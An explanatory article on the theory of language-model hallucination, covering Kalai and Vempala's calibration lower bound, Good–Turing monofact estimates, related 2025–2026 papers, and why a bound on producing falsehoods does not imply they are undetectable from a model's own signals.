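# Impossibility results on detecting hallucinations from a language model's own outputs

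## What it means to detect a hallucination, and what counts as one source of information

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the world made by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Detecting hallucinations can mean finding such statements or determining whether a given model makes them at all. Several mathematical papers since 2024 bear on the limits of detection, and people often condense them into the claim that nobody can reliably detect a model's falsehoods from signals that all come from one source of information, such as the model itself. Whether anyone has proved this depends largely on what "detect", "reliably" and "source" mean.

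An invented citation is one example of a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama's was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001).

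Suppose an observer has only ChatGPT's answer and has never heard of Kalai. The title is plausible for a machine-learning dissertation, and nothing in the wording reveals the error. The observer could ask the question a few more times and see whether the title changes. With deeper access to the system, they could look at the probability the model assigned to each word, or at the network's internal activations as it wrote. They could also ask another model, such as DeepSeek, or check the Carnegie Mellon library catalogue, which would quickly settle the matter.

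### Model, detector, score

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as simply a probability distribution over texts. Every possible string of tokens (words or pieces of words) has some probability, and the model generates text by drawing from that distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

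D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) · D(t₂ | t₁) · … · D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Given a prompt x, the model draws an answer y from the distribution D(y | x). The model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine these probabilities. The definition does not refer to truth, so the right dissertation title and the wrong one are both simply strings with probabilities. Training on mostly true text can make true strings more probable, which is why a quantity taken from the model can carry some information about truth.

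Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different things. In *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) separate factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is support from a given source text. A summary can be true but unsupported by its source, or faithful to a source that is wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose keeping the word for confident errors, so that a suitably hedged mistake no longer counts. A theorem about one of these notions may not hold for another, and the detection results people usually cite are about falsehood.

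A detector is any procedure for judging whether a statement is a hallucination, or whether a model as a whole hallucinates. A signal is a quantity the detector uses. Most detectors turn their signals into a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. To compare detectors without fixing the threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random false statement a higher suspicion score than a random true one. For example, if three false statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the false statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

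Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and used the stated confidence as a sign of correctness. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36. A value below 0.5 means that, on those questions, the models tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in correct ones.

### What the signals depend on

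The observer's options in the dissertation case correspond to six kinds of signal.

| Signal | What it depends on | What a detector does with it |
|---|---|---|
| One text | The model's weights, the prompt, chance | Counts words, looks for hedging |
| Repeated answers | The model's weights, the prompt, chance | Measures how far the answers agree |
| Token probabilities | The model's weights, the prompt, the answer | Treats low probability as doubt |
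| Hidden states | The model's weights, the prompt, the answer | Runs a small classifier on them |
| A second model | The second model's weights, the text it reads | Asks for a verdict, or reads its hidden states |
| An outside document | Whoever wrote the document, and the search that found it | Checks whether it supports the answer |

The text alone gives weak clues. Mason and Anand found that invented answers tend to be long, and length by itself detected them with an AUROC of 0.63 on their questions. A reader who spots the false title because they know Kalai's work is using their own memory, which is another source of information.

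Agreement between repeated answers takes slightly more work to measure. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language models, describes a case in which a model answers a clinical question ten times. Grouped by meaning, the answers split seven, two and one. The entropy of that split, a standard measure of spread, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80, against a maximum of about 1.10 for three equal groups. A detector treats this much spread as a warning. If all ten answers had agreed, the entropy would have been zero, whether they agreed on the truth or on the same invention.

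Many commercial systems do not provide access to token probabilities or hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the network's layers compute before producing the next-token probabilities. A detector usually reads them with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on statements already labeled true or false. Those labels come from people or reference works, so the probe depends on outside information even though, once trained, it takes only the model's hidden states as input.

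A second model can judge the answer, or it can read the answer and supply hidden states for a detector to use. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) take the second approach with a separate "observer" model, so the detector needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Belikova and Rykov point out that this replaces one signal with another, and they ask researchers to report the substitution.

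Chaturvedi and colleagues continue their clinical case with an example that checks an answer against an outside document. A medical guideline supports three of the answer's four claims, which gives a score of 0.75. This is below the operator's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a human for review.

The signals in the first four rows of the table all come from the model's weights θ, the prompt x and the random numbers used in sampling. One answer y is a draw from the distribution that θ and x fix, and ten answers are ten such draws. The token probabilities are values of that same distribution at y, and the hidden states are intermediate results in calculating those values. No other information enters after training. If Kalai had given the dissertation a different title, but the weights and the prompt were the same, all four signals would behave just as they do now, even though the correct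 answer would be different.

Signals share an information source when an observer computes them all from the same thing. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), which classifies hallucinations by the signals that can detect them, applies the same view to hidden states, treating them as a deeper level of access to the flow of information that ends in token probabilities.

Signals with a common source can still differ. Chauhan sorts wrong answers by agreement across attempts and by token probability. A model may give a different wrong answer on each attempt, all with high token probabilities, or it may repeat the same wrong answer with low token probabilities each time. A detector that combines both signals can catch errors that one signal alone would miss, but it gains no information about the world beyond what θ and x contain.

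The sources in the table's last two rows may not be fully independent of the model. A judge that learned from much the same web pages as the model may share its misconception and so approve the error. Chauhan treats independence as a matter of degree, with judges ranging from the model itself, through the other models under test, to one from a separate provider. A web page may also repeat the fabrication it is supposed to expose, as Mason and Anand note. When someone pastes a reference text into the prompt, x contains outside information, and the model's own signals then depend on it too.

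### Three questions

The popular claim runs together three questions that have different answers.

One question is how often a model must produce falsehoods. The answer is a rate that doesn't depend on an observer. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model whose probabilities match actual frequencies must, under certain conditions, hallucinate at a rate close to the share of training facts that appeared only once.

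Another question is whether an observer can tell if a model ever produces a falsehood. The answer is a single yes or no about the whole model. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat the model as the set G of statements it can produce and the truth as a set K, and ask whether G lies inside K. They prove that a detector that has seen only true statements cannot determine this for most collections of candidate truths.

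The user with the dubious dissertation title has a more practical question: can an observer tell whether this one answer is true or false? AUROC measures success at that task, and experiments with detectors address it. The only argument that is about a single source addresses it too. It says that two worlds may look identical through that source even though the answer is true in one and false in the other.

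Answering one of these questions may help very little with the others. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probability and actual frequency agree, and the error rate is known exactly. But the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer (the AUROC is 0.5). Conversely, a model could be wrong half the time and its errors could still be easy to detect, if its wrong answers always came with low token probabilities.

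The one real link between the two tasks is that an observer who could perfectly sort true statements from false ones, and could go through everything the model is able to produce, would eventually give the right answer on whether it ever hallucinates. Checking one item at a time, the observer could answer "it never hallucinates" until a false statement turned up and "it does" from then on. The answer would change at most once and be right in the end. The reverse does not hold, since learning that a model sometimes hallucinates does not show which of its answers are false.

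### The broad claim

In these terms, the claim is that no detector can reliably sort a model's individual answers into true and false when all the detector's signals come from one source of information. Neither Kalai and Vempala nor Karbasi and colleagues state this as a theorem.

Versions of this claim are in circulation, though. Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only output text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications, and they prove this within a formal model. Their claim is narrower than the popular one because it covers only text. In the same paper, they test a detector that uses the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which has the same source as the text, and get an AUROC of 0.757, clearly better than chance.

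Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, comes closer to the broad form. Karpowicz argues that the truth of a statement depends on something external to the model, so in some cases nothing measured inside the model can guarantee that an answer is right. Karpowicz also accepts that internal signals can be predictive on average. The two positions are compatible, and whether a detector works "reliably" depends on which standard the word refers to. A single failure disqualifies a detector if the standard is a guarantee for every answer, but if the standard is being right much more often than chance, only measurement can show whether a detector meets it.

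A detector can sometimes catch a hallucination without knowing the right answer. The essay *detection is not a strategy* (2026) therefore goes too far when it offers a simpler reason for pessimism, that "to catch a hallucination, your detector has to know the right answer." Kalai and colleagues asked a single model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because a person has only one birthday, an observer can conclude that at least two of these answers are false without knowing the right date or using any source except the model. The same check would find nothing wrong with a model that gave 3 July every time, whether or not that date was right.

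## How often a calibrated model must hallucinate: Kalai and Vempala's lower bound

Kalai and Vempala use an example to separate predicting text from generating true text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is right to give "sandwich" a high probability after "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences from the same probabilities will report lunches that nobody ate. People keep writing about new lunches, so a good predictor has to reserve some probability for lunches absent from its training data. Nothing in the data shows which of the countless possible lunches are real, so most of the reserved probability goes to false ones. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates as a result.

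### Factoids and the missing mass

The theorem concerns a large finite set Y of factoids, which are arbitrary, plausible pieces of information such as who ate what, where and when. The true factoids are the facts, F, and the false ones are the hallucinations, H. Each document contains at most one factoid, though documents may word the same factoid differently. Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source of the training data contains factoid y. The source never contains falsehoods, so p(y) is zero for every y in H.

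The training data are n independent draws from this source. The factoids in them form the observed set O. The rest of Y is the unobserved set U, which consists of all the hallucinations and the facts that do not appear in the training data. The trained model also generates documents, and g(y) is the probability that a generated document contains factoid y. The model's hallucination rate is g(H), the total probability it gives to false factoids.

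The missing mass p(U) is the probability that the next document from the source contains a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can compute it directly, because p is unknown, but Alan Turing devised an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one training document and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. If it does not, that document would have been news to someone who had only the rest. The share of such documents is the monofact rate (the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n), and it estimates the chance that the next document will be news as well. The averages of the two quantities are

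average monofact rate = Σ p(y) · (1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹

average missing mass = Σ p(y) · (1 − p(y))ⁿ

and they differ by at most 1/n.

Suppose a world has 1,000,000 factoids, of which 1,000 are true and equally likely to appear, and 693 training documents. Each fact is missing from the documents with probability (1 − 1/1,000)⁶⁹³, or about 0.50. The training data therefore contain about 500 of the facts, about 347 of them exactly once, so the monofact rate is 347/693 ≈ 0.50. This matches the missing mass, and an observer could calculate the monofact rate without knowing that the world has 1,000 facts.

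### Calibration over factoids

To adapt calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, to a model that generates text, Kalai and Vempala put all factoids with the same g(y) into one group B. The model is calibrated if, in every group, g(y) equals the average of the true probabilities:

g(y) = p(B) / |B| for every y in B

Here p(B) is the group's total probability under the source, and |B| is the number of factoids in the group. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between g and this group-averaged version of p, that is, half the sum of their absolute differences over all factoids. It ranges from 0 to 1. Because exact ties are rare in practice, the theorem also allows groups of factoids with similar probabilities.

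Several very different models are calibrated in the 1,000-fact world, as the table shows.

| Model | Probability of each observed fact | Probability of each unobserved factoid | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 0.001 | 0.001 if true, 0 if false | 0 | 0% |
| Memorize and spread | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | About 0 | 50% |
| Every factoid equal | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 99.9% |
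| Training facts only | 0.002 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Everything except training facts | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | Nearly 100% |

A model that copies the source exactly is calibrated and never hallucinates. But nobody could train it from these 693 documents, because that would require knowing which 500 of the 999,500 unobserved factoids are true. The theorem is therefore about what an algorithm can learn from data, and it doesn't rule out a perfect model.

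Calibration in this sense differs from the more familiar calibration of next-token probabilities. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated token by token but hardly hallucinate, because most of what they produce is gibberish. Any fact can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of a particular string is little guide to the probability of the fact. Working with factoids avoids both problems, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that computing this kind of miscalibration is intractable for many models.

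### The bound

Both the world and the training data are random in this framework. A prior distribution over possible worlds yields a source p, and the source yields the n training documents. Corollary 1 of the paper is that, for any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

g(H) ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The monofact rate estimates the missing mass. Miscalibration is subtracted because a model can give up calibration to shift probability away from unobserved factoids. There are at most e^(−s) times as many facts as hallucinations, so s measures how rare facts are. The square-root term accounts for error in the Good–Turing estimate and shrinks as the training data grows. δ is the accepted probability of failure, and a smaller δ makes both of the last two terms larger. The inequality does not involve an observer or detector.

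In the small world, e^(−s) is 1,000/999,000, or about 0.001. With δ = 0.1, the third term is 0.03 and the fourth is 0.19, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least 0.50 − 0.03 − 0.19 ≈ 0.28. Most of the reduction from 0.50 comes from the tiny sample. If everything were a thousand times bigger, with 693,000 documents, the fourth term would fall to 0.006 and the bound would rise to about 0.46.

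### Why it holds

In the proof, Kalai and Vempala draw the training data first and then draw a world from the posterior distribution, meaning the worlds that remain possible given those data, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives the same joint probabilities as drawing a world first and then training data from it. Once the training data are fixed, so are O, U and the model's distribution g, and the only remaining uncertainty is which unobserved factoids are true.

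Write q for the group-averaged version of p. Total variation distance limits how far g and q can differ on any set, so

g(U) ≥ q(U) − miscalibration

Some of U is true, though. Every observed factoid is a fact, so the hallucinations are exactly the members of U that are not in F, and g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U). Substituting the first line into this, then adding and subtracting p(U), gives

g(H) ≥ p(U) − miscalibration − [p(U) − q(U)] − g(F ∩ U)

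This is already the theorem apart from two corrections, and the rest of the proof shows that both are small.

The correction g(F ∩ U) is the probability that the model happens to generate a true factoid that was not in its training data. Its expected value is the sum of g(y) · Pr(y is true) over the unobserved factoids, which cannot exceed the largest Pr(y is true) among them. If all unobserved factoids are equally likely to be true, that probability is the expected share of U that is true, which is at most e^(−s). In the small world it is 500/999,500, or 0.0005. No choice of g can raise the expected value above this, because the training data don't make any unobserved factoid more likely to be true than another.

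The correction p(U) − q(U) is the probability that averaging moves from unobserved factoids to observed ones, which can only happen in a group that contains both. Suppose a group has u unobserved factoids with total probability P, and o observed ones. After averaging, the unobserved factoids have total probability at least P · u/(u + o), so they lose at most P · o/(u + o). This is at most o · (P/u), the number of observed factoids times the average probability of an unobserved one. Summed over all groups, the expected loss is at most |O| times the largest expected p(y) for any y in U. This bound is also at most e^(−s) if all unobserved factoids have the same expected probability. In the small world, it is 500 × 0.0000005 = 0.00025.

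The expected sum of the corrections is at most 2e^(−s). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the sum reaches 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The monofact rate exceeds the missing mass by more than √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) with probability at most δ/3. The probability that either happens is therefore at most δ, which completes the proof.

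Much of the gap between 0.28 and 0.50 in the example is therefore slack. The formula allows 0.03 for the corrections, which average less than 0.001.

No general lower bound for calibrated models can be much higher than the monofact rate, because the table's memorize-and-spread model is nearly calibrated and never hallucinates more often than that. Kalai and Vempala build such a model for any world by spreading probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over U and the rest evenly over O. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n). In the small world, half of its documents are false, and about one in 4,000 contains a true fact from outside the training data. Kalai and Vempala concede that the model is neither efficient nor a good language model, but the argument depends only on its calibration and hallucination rate.

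### What the assumptions rule out

The bound is informative only if falsehoods heavily outnumber facts. For statements that come in true-false pairs, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, s is 0 and the third term is 3/δ, which exceeds any possible monofact rate. For birthdays, as Kalai and colleagues note, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is only about 0.08 when δ = 0.1.

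Regularity, the more demanding assumption, requires all unobserved factoids to be equally likely to be true and to have the same expected probability of appearing in a document. Birthdays violate both requirements. Once the training data contain someone's birthday, every other date for that person is certainly false, while every date is still possible for a person who never came up. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the third term by a factor r, the ratio of the most likely unobserved factoid's probability to the average. If the training data cover half the people, and everyone is equally likely to come up, r is about 2 and the term grows from 0.08 to 0.16, but the bound still holds.

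The lower bound is uninformative when facts follow strong patterns, because the factor r becomes too large. For example, some people eat the same lunch at the same place every day, and an algorithm that learns this can correctly report lunches it has no record of. Facts also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had a sandwich at Salumeria on Tuesday, then it is certainly true that she has eaten at Salumeria, even though that may be a separate, unobserved factoid.

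The regularity assumption is harder to justify in science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that regularity leaves almost no probability for true statements outside the training data, so a model that satisfied it could hardly ever discover anything. Yet models do contribute to discoveries. The paper cites a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, that a mathematician found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

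The paper replaces full regularity with a "frontier" of conjectures, each true with probability between α and β given the training data. Regularity still holds outside the frontier. Within it, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every conjecture has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one discovery per hallucination. A calibrated model whose guesses all fell within such a frontier would hallucinate at a rate of about half the missing mass, compared with nearly all of it under full regularity.

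To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They varied the monofact rate of the training data from 0 to 1 and scored the models on materials added to a public database after the training snapshot. On these later materials, a higher monofact rate led to more correct formulas. On unseen materials from the training snapshot, it led to both more correct formulas and more hallucinations. The match with the theory is loose, because a monofact here is a combination of chemical elements that appears once, rather than a statement that appears once. Still, the result supports the idea that the monofact rate indicates how much a model will generate beyond its training data, while the structure of the subject determines how much of that is false.

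The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it is in practice. The source contains no errors and never changes, and there are no prompts. Errors in the data would probably raise the hallucination rate, but Kalai and Vempala concede that some real-world complications could lower it. For instance, models might learn more reliably from documents that contain several facts each. Prompts can raise or lower the rate. A request for the names of the "15 Elves of San Salami" encourages a model to invent them, while a prompt that contains the relevant fact makes invention unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues have since proved a version of the bound that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

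The clean-data assumption also affects what "fact" means. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, observe that in this framework a fact is anything the source can contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a model "hallucinates" whenever it generates a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala note that the framework could define F separately from the source, but this would require more notation. In the simple version, g(H) is the rate of false statements only if the source covers every true statement of the relevant kind.

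### Innovation

Das and Srivastava also ask which property of a calibrated model forces it to hallucinate, and they identify the innovation rate g(U), the probability that the model generates something absent from its training data. Their result assumes that facts are sparse and that unobserved factoids are equally likely to be true, which is the first half of regularity. It doesn't require calibration or equal expected probabilities.

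Let K be the largest number of facts the world can contain. Each unobserved factoid is then true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at most that fraction of the innovation rate falls on truths. A Markov-style argument turns the average into a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

In the small world with δ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 0.99, so at least 99% of the probability a model puts outside its training data goes to falsehoods. For the memorize-and-spread model, this gives a hallucination rate of at least 0.495, much closer to the actual rate of 0.50 than the bound of 0.28 from Corollary 1. Because the result also covers miscalibrated models, poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination; the model has to stop generating new statements.

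A second guarantee is weaker but almost certain to hold. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K + 1). If no single unobserved factoid gets more than g(U)/(K + 1), the K possible truths together get at most K·g(U)/(K + 1), so falsehoods get at least g(U)/(K + 1). If one factoid does get more, it is almost surely false, which in the small world means false 99.9% of the time.

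These bounds start from the model's output, while Corollary 1 starts from the training data. Getting back to the training data is expensive. Das and Srivastava show that calibration forces an innovation rate of at least p(U)/(K + 1), which leads to

g(H) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − miscalibration

For a calibrated model in the small world this is about 0.0005, or one hallucination in 2,000 documents, which is too low a bound to matter much in practice. Comparing it with 0.28 is a little unfair, because Corollary 1 uses both halves of regularity. Without the second half, the third term in Kalai and Vempala's bound is multiplied by n and becomes about 21, which makes the bound useless. The newer bound has no such factor, and for a calibrated model it stays above zero as long as the missing mass exceeds (K + 1)/(δ|U|), which is about 0.01 in the small world.

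*Innovation* experiments with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. On a table of 10,000 invented biographies, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, which is unsurprising when the details follow no pattern. On customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that human and AI judges rejected as reviews. The judges were assessing whether a text reads like a review, which has little to do with whether it is true.

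### Giving up calibration

Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily change. Ordinary pretraining tends to produce it. If a model gave some group of statements too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss, so a well-trained model should have few such errors.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested how far calibration extends to the meaning of answers. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models (pretrained only) were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models trained further as assistants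 were often overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematical problems even in base models.

This supports the theorem's premise for base models only indirectly, because confidence in answers to questions differs from agreement between g and p over all factoids. The premise is doubtful for the chatbots people use, which have had further training.

Accurate prediction alone does not force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its log-loss, the usual measure of prediction, is at most log 100 higher than the ordinary model's, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long text. The lower bound allows this because the model is badly miscalibrated.

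Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate, the monofact rate and miscalibration move together. They trained bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a plausible falsehood by joining the start of one true record to the end of another. They varied how often records repeated to move the monofact rate from 0 to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate reached only about half the monofact rate, but miscalibration also rose, so the result is compatible with the bound.

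They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting some training records twice. In some cases, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate, because the models more often reproduced records they had been trained on. Miao and Kearns tried something similar with T5-small, an older neural language model, on synthetic biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing facts on request held steady, although it would have kept improving under normal training. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

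The hallucination rate depends on the direction of the miscalibration as much as on its size. In the table above, the model that repeats only training facts never hallucinates and the model that avoids them hallucinates nearly 100% of the time, yet both have a miscalibration of 0.50. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a milder version of this contrast when they repeated the bigram experiment with 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 of them true. Putting extra weight on training facts lowered hallucinations modestly and unevenly. Adding random noise, as engineers do to protect private records, raised them, and more noise raised them further, because it spread probability onto combinations absent from the data. The formula subtracts miscalibration in both cases, since a lower bound has to allow for the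 kind that reduces hallucinations most.

### Which facts the bound covers

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They use it to explain why developers follow pretraining with further training that reduces hallucinations but makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated.

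Even for a calibrated base model, the bound covers only some kinds of fact. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong, even if nobody has ever written them down. Facts repeated many times in the training data don't add to the monofact rate. The bound applies separately to each type of fact, with slightly larger error terms, so a single model can have a high minimum hallucination rate for one type and almost none for another. For example, if half of all posts about lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

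References to books and articles, by contrast, usually appear more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that their theorem gives no reason for models to invent references, and they suggest other causes, such as a model too small to store everything in its training data. Dissertation titles are probably repeated often too, in which case the theorem does not explain why three chatbots got the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong.

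## Why a bound on producing falsehoods is not a bound on detecting them

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is a lower bound on how much of a calibrated model's output is false. To use it against hallucination detectors, people need a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A calibrated model must hallucinate.
2. Whatever an observer measures in the model, such as token probabilities or hidden states, reflects only what the model has learned.
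3. So nothing an observer measures in the model can reveal its hallucinations.

Statement 1 holds under the theorem's assumptions, and statement 2 is true almost by definition. But statement 3 doesn't follow from them without another premise, that the measurements look the same whether the model generates a falsehood or a truth.

A model can generate a statement that it rates as unlikely, so its having generated the statement does not establish that premise. A model generates text by random draw, and a random draw often lands on something improbable if there are enough improbable options. Suppose one person holds half the tickets in a raffle and 1,000 other people share the rest equally. Half the time, the winner is someone who had a 1 in 2,000 chance. Anyone who knows how many tickets each person holds can tell whether the winner was unlikely to win.

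Kalai and Vempala make a similar point in their review of earlier work. They note that researchers can identify hallucinations "purely from the LM itself", using its weights, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. They consider this consistent with their result because even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text well. Hallucination then comes from the goal, and the model may still contain information that marks a statement as a guess.

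Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, state the missing premise precisely as the claim that a signal has the same distribution over true answers as over false ones. If that holds, no test based on the signal can work. They examined the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities in 80 pairings of a model with a set of questions. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80, though usually not by much (the median gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1). The missing premise was therefore mostly false for those models and questions.

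### Detection in the 1,000-fact world

In the 1,000-fact world, the premise fails almost completely. The memorize-and-spread model gives each of the 500 facts in its training data a probability of 0.001, and each of the 999,500 unobserved factoids a probability of about 0.0000005. Suppose a detector flags every output whose probability is below 0.0001. In a million generated documents, there will be about

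- 500,000 facts from the training data, none of which the detector flags
- 499,750 hallucinations, all of which it flags
- 250 true facts from outside the training data, all of which it flags by mistake.

The detector catches every hallucination and wrongly flags 250 of the 500,250 true outputs, or 0.05%. Its AUROC is 0.9998. Half of what this model generates is false, as the theory predicts for a calibrated model, but the model's own probabilities are an almost perfect detector.

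Other calibrated models are harder to check, because calibration allows a model to give falsehoods the same probability as facts. For example, it could give each of 500 randomly chosen unobserved factoids the probability of a training fact, 0.0005. In the extreme case, it gives all million factoids the same probability.

| Calibrated model | Hallucination rate | AUROC of the model's own probability | AUROC of a list of training facts |
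|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize and spread | 50% | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| The same, with 500 random factoids mixed in | 75% | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Every factoid equal | 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to all three models, but the AUROC of a model's own probability ranges from chance level to nearly perfect across them. The bound therefore does not determine how well that probability detects falsehoods.

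The last column is for a detector that has the training data and flags any factoid absent from it. This detector never misses a hallucination, because the training data contain no falsehoods. Das and Srivastava use the same fact for the easy half of their result, that a model can hallucinate only if it generates something new. The detector raises few false alarms with the first two models because nearly everything new is false, which is the harder half of the result. With the third model, half of the rare true outputs are new, so the detector wrongly flags that half.

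Detection is easier for both detectors in the small world than in real text. All the small world's facts are equally common, so the training facts are 2,000 times as probable as anything else under the memorize-and-spread model. In real text, some true facts are very rare, and a model may give them little more probability than it gives a fabrication. A sentence may also have a low probability only because its wording is unusual.

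### What the assumptions do rule out

Both detectors separate what the model learned from what it made up. Neither can identify the 250 true statements among the 500,000 it flags. Under the theorem's assumptions, no detector that uses only the model and its training data can identify them better than chance.

The reason is the half of regularity that concerns truth. Given the training data, every unobserved factoid has the same probability q of being true. Take any two of them, y and y′. Then

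Pr(y true, y′ false) = q − Pr(both true) = Pr(y false, y′ true)

If exactly one of the two unobserved factoids is true, each is equally likely to be the true one. A detector that uses only the training data and the model has no further information about the world, so it ranks the pair correctly half the time. On average over the worlds that fit the training data, its AUROC on unobserved factoids is 0.5. This applies to detectors that use token probabilities, hidden states, repeated answers or any combination of them, because the model is a product of the training data (and perhaps some random numbers). It also applies to detectors that use a second model trained on the same documents.

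A proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) relies on the same idea. If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, such as an obscure person's birthday, the trained model doesn't depend on that answer. Training the model first and then picking the birthday at random from 365 days would be mathematically equivalent, so nothing inside the model can predict the birthday.

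This half of regularity is the closest Kalai and Vempala's framework comes to the popular claim. Das and Srivastava describe it as formalizing the idea that, outside the training data, a model has "no reliable signal" to tell facts from hallucinations. The theorem can't be used to prove that no such signal exists, because it assumes this. Whether the assumption holds for a given subject is an empirical question, and it is plausible for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic.

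How much the blind spot matters depends on how many of the model's new statements are true. In the small world, so few are true that a detector could flag every new statement and reject almost no true ones. In a field like materials science, it could reject many. Suppose half of a model's outputs are known facts and half are conjectures, and half of the conjectures are true, as in the "frontier" that Uzunoglu and colleagues describe. A detector that flags everything new still catches all the hallucinations, but it also flags every true conjecture, which is a third of the true outputs.

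### Calibration and discrimination

People who argue from the bound to undetectability also tend to mistake calibration for discrimination. Suppose a model names the architects of 100 buildings and gets 80 right. Here are three ways it could attach a confidence to each answer.

| Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for 72 right and 8 wrong answers, 0.4 for 8 right and 12 wrong ones | Yes | 0.75 |
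| 0.51 for every right answer, 0.50 for every wrong one | No | 1 |

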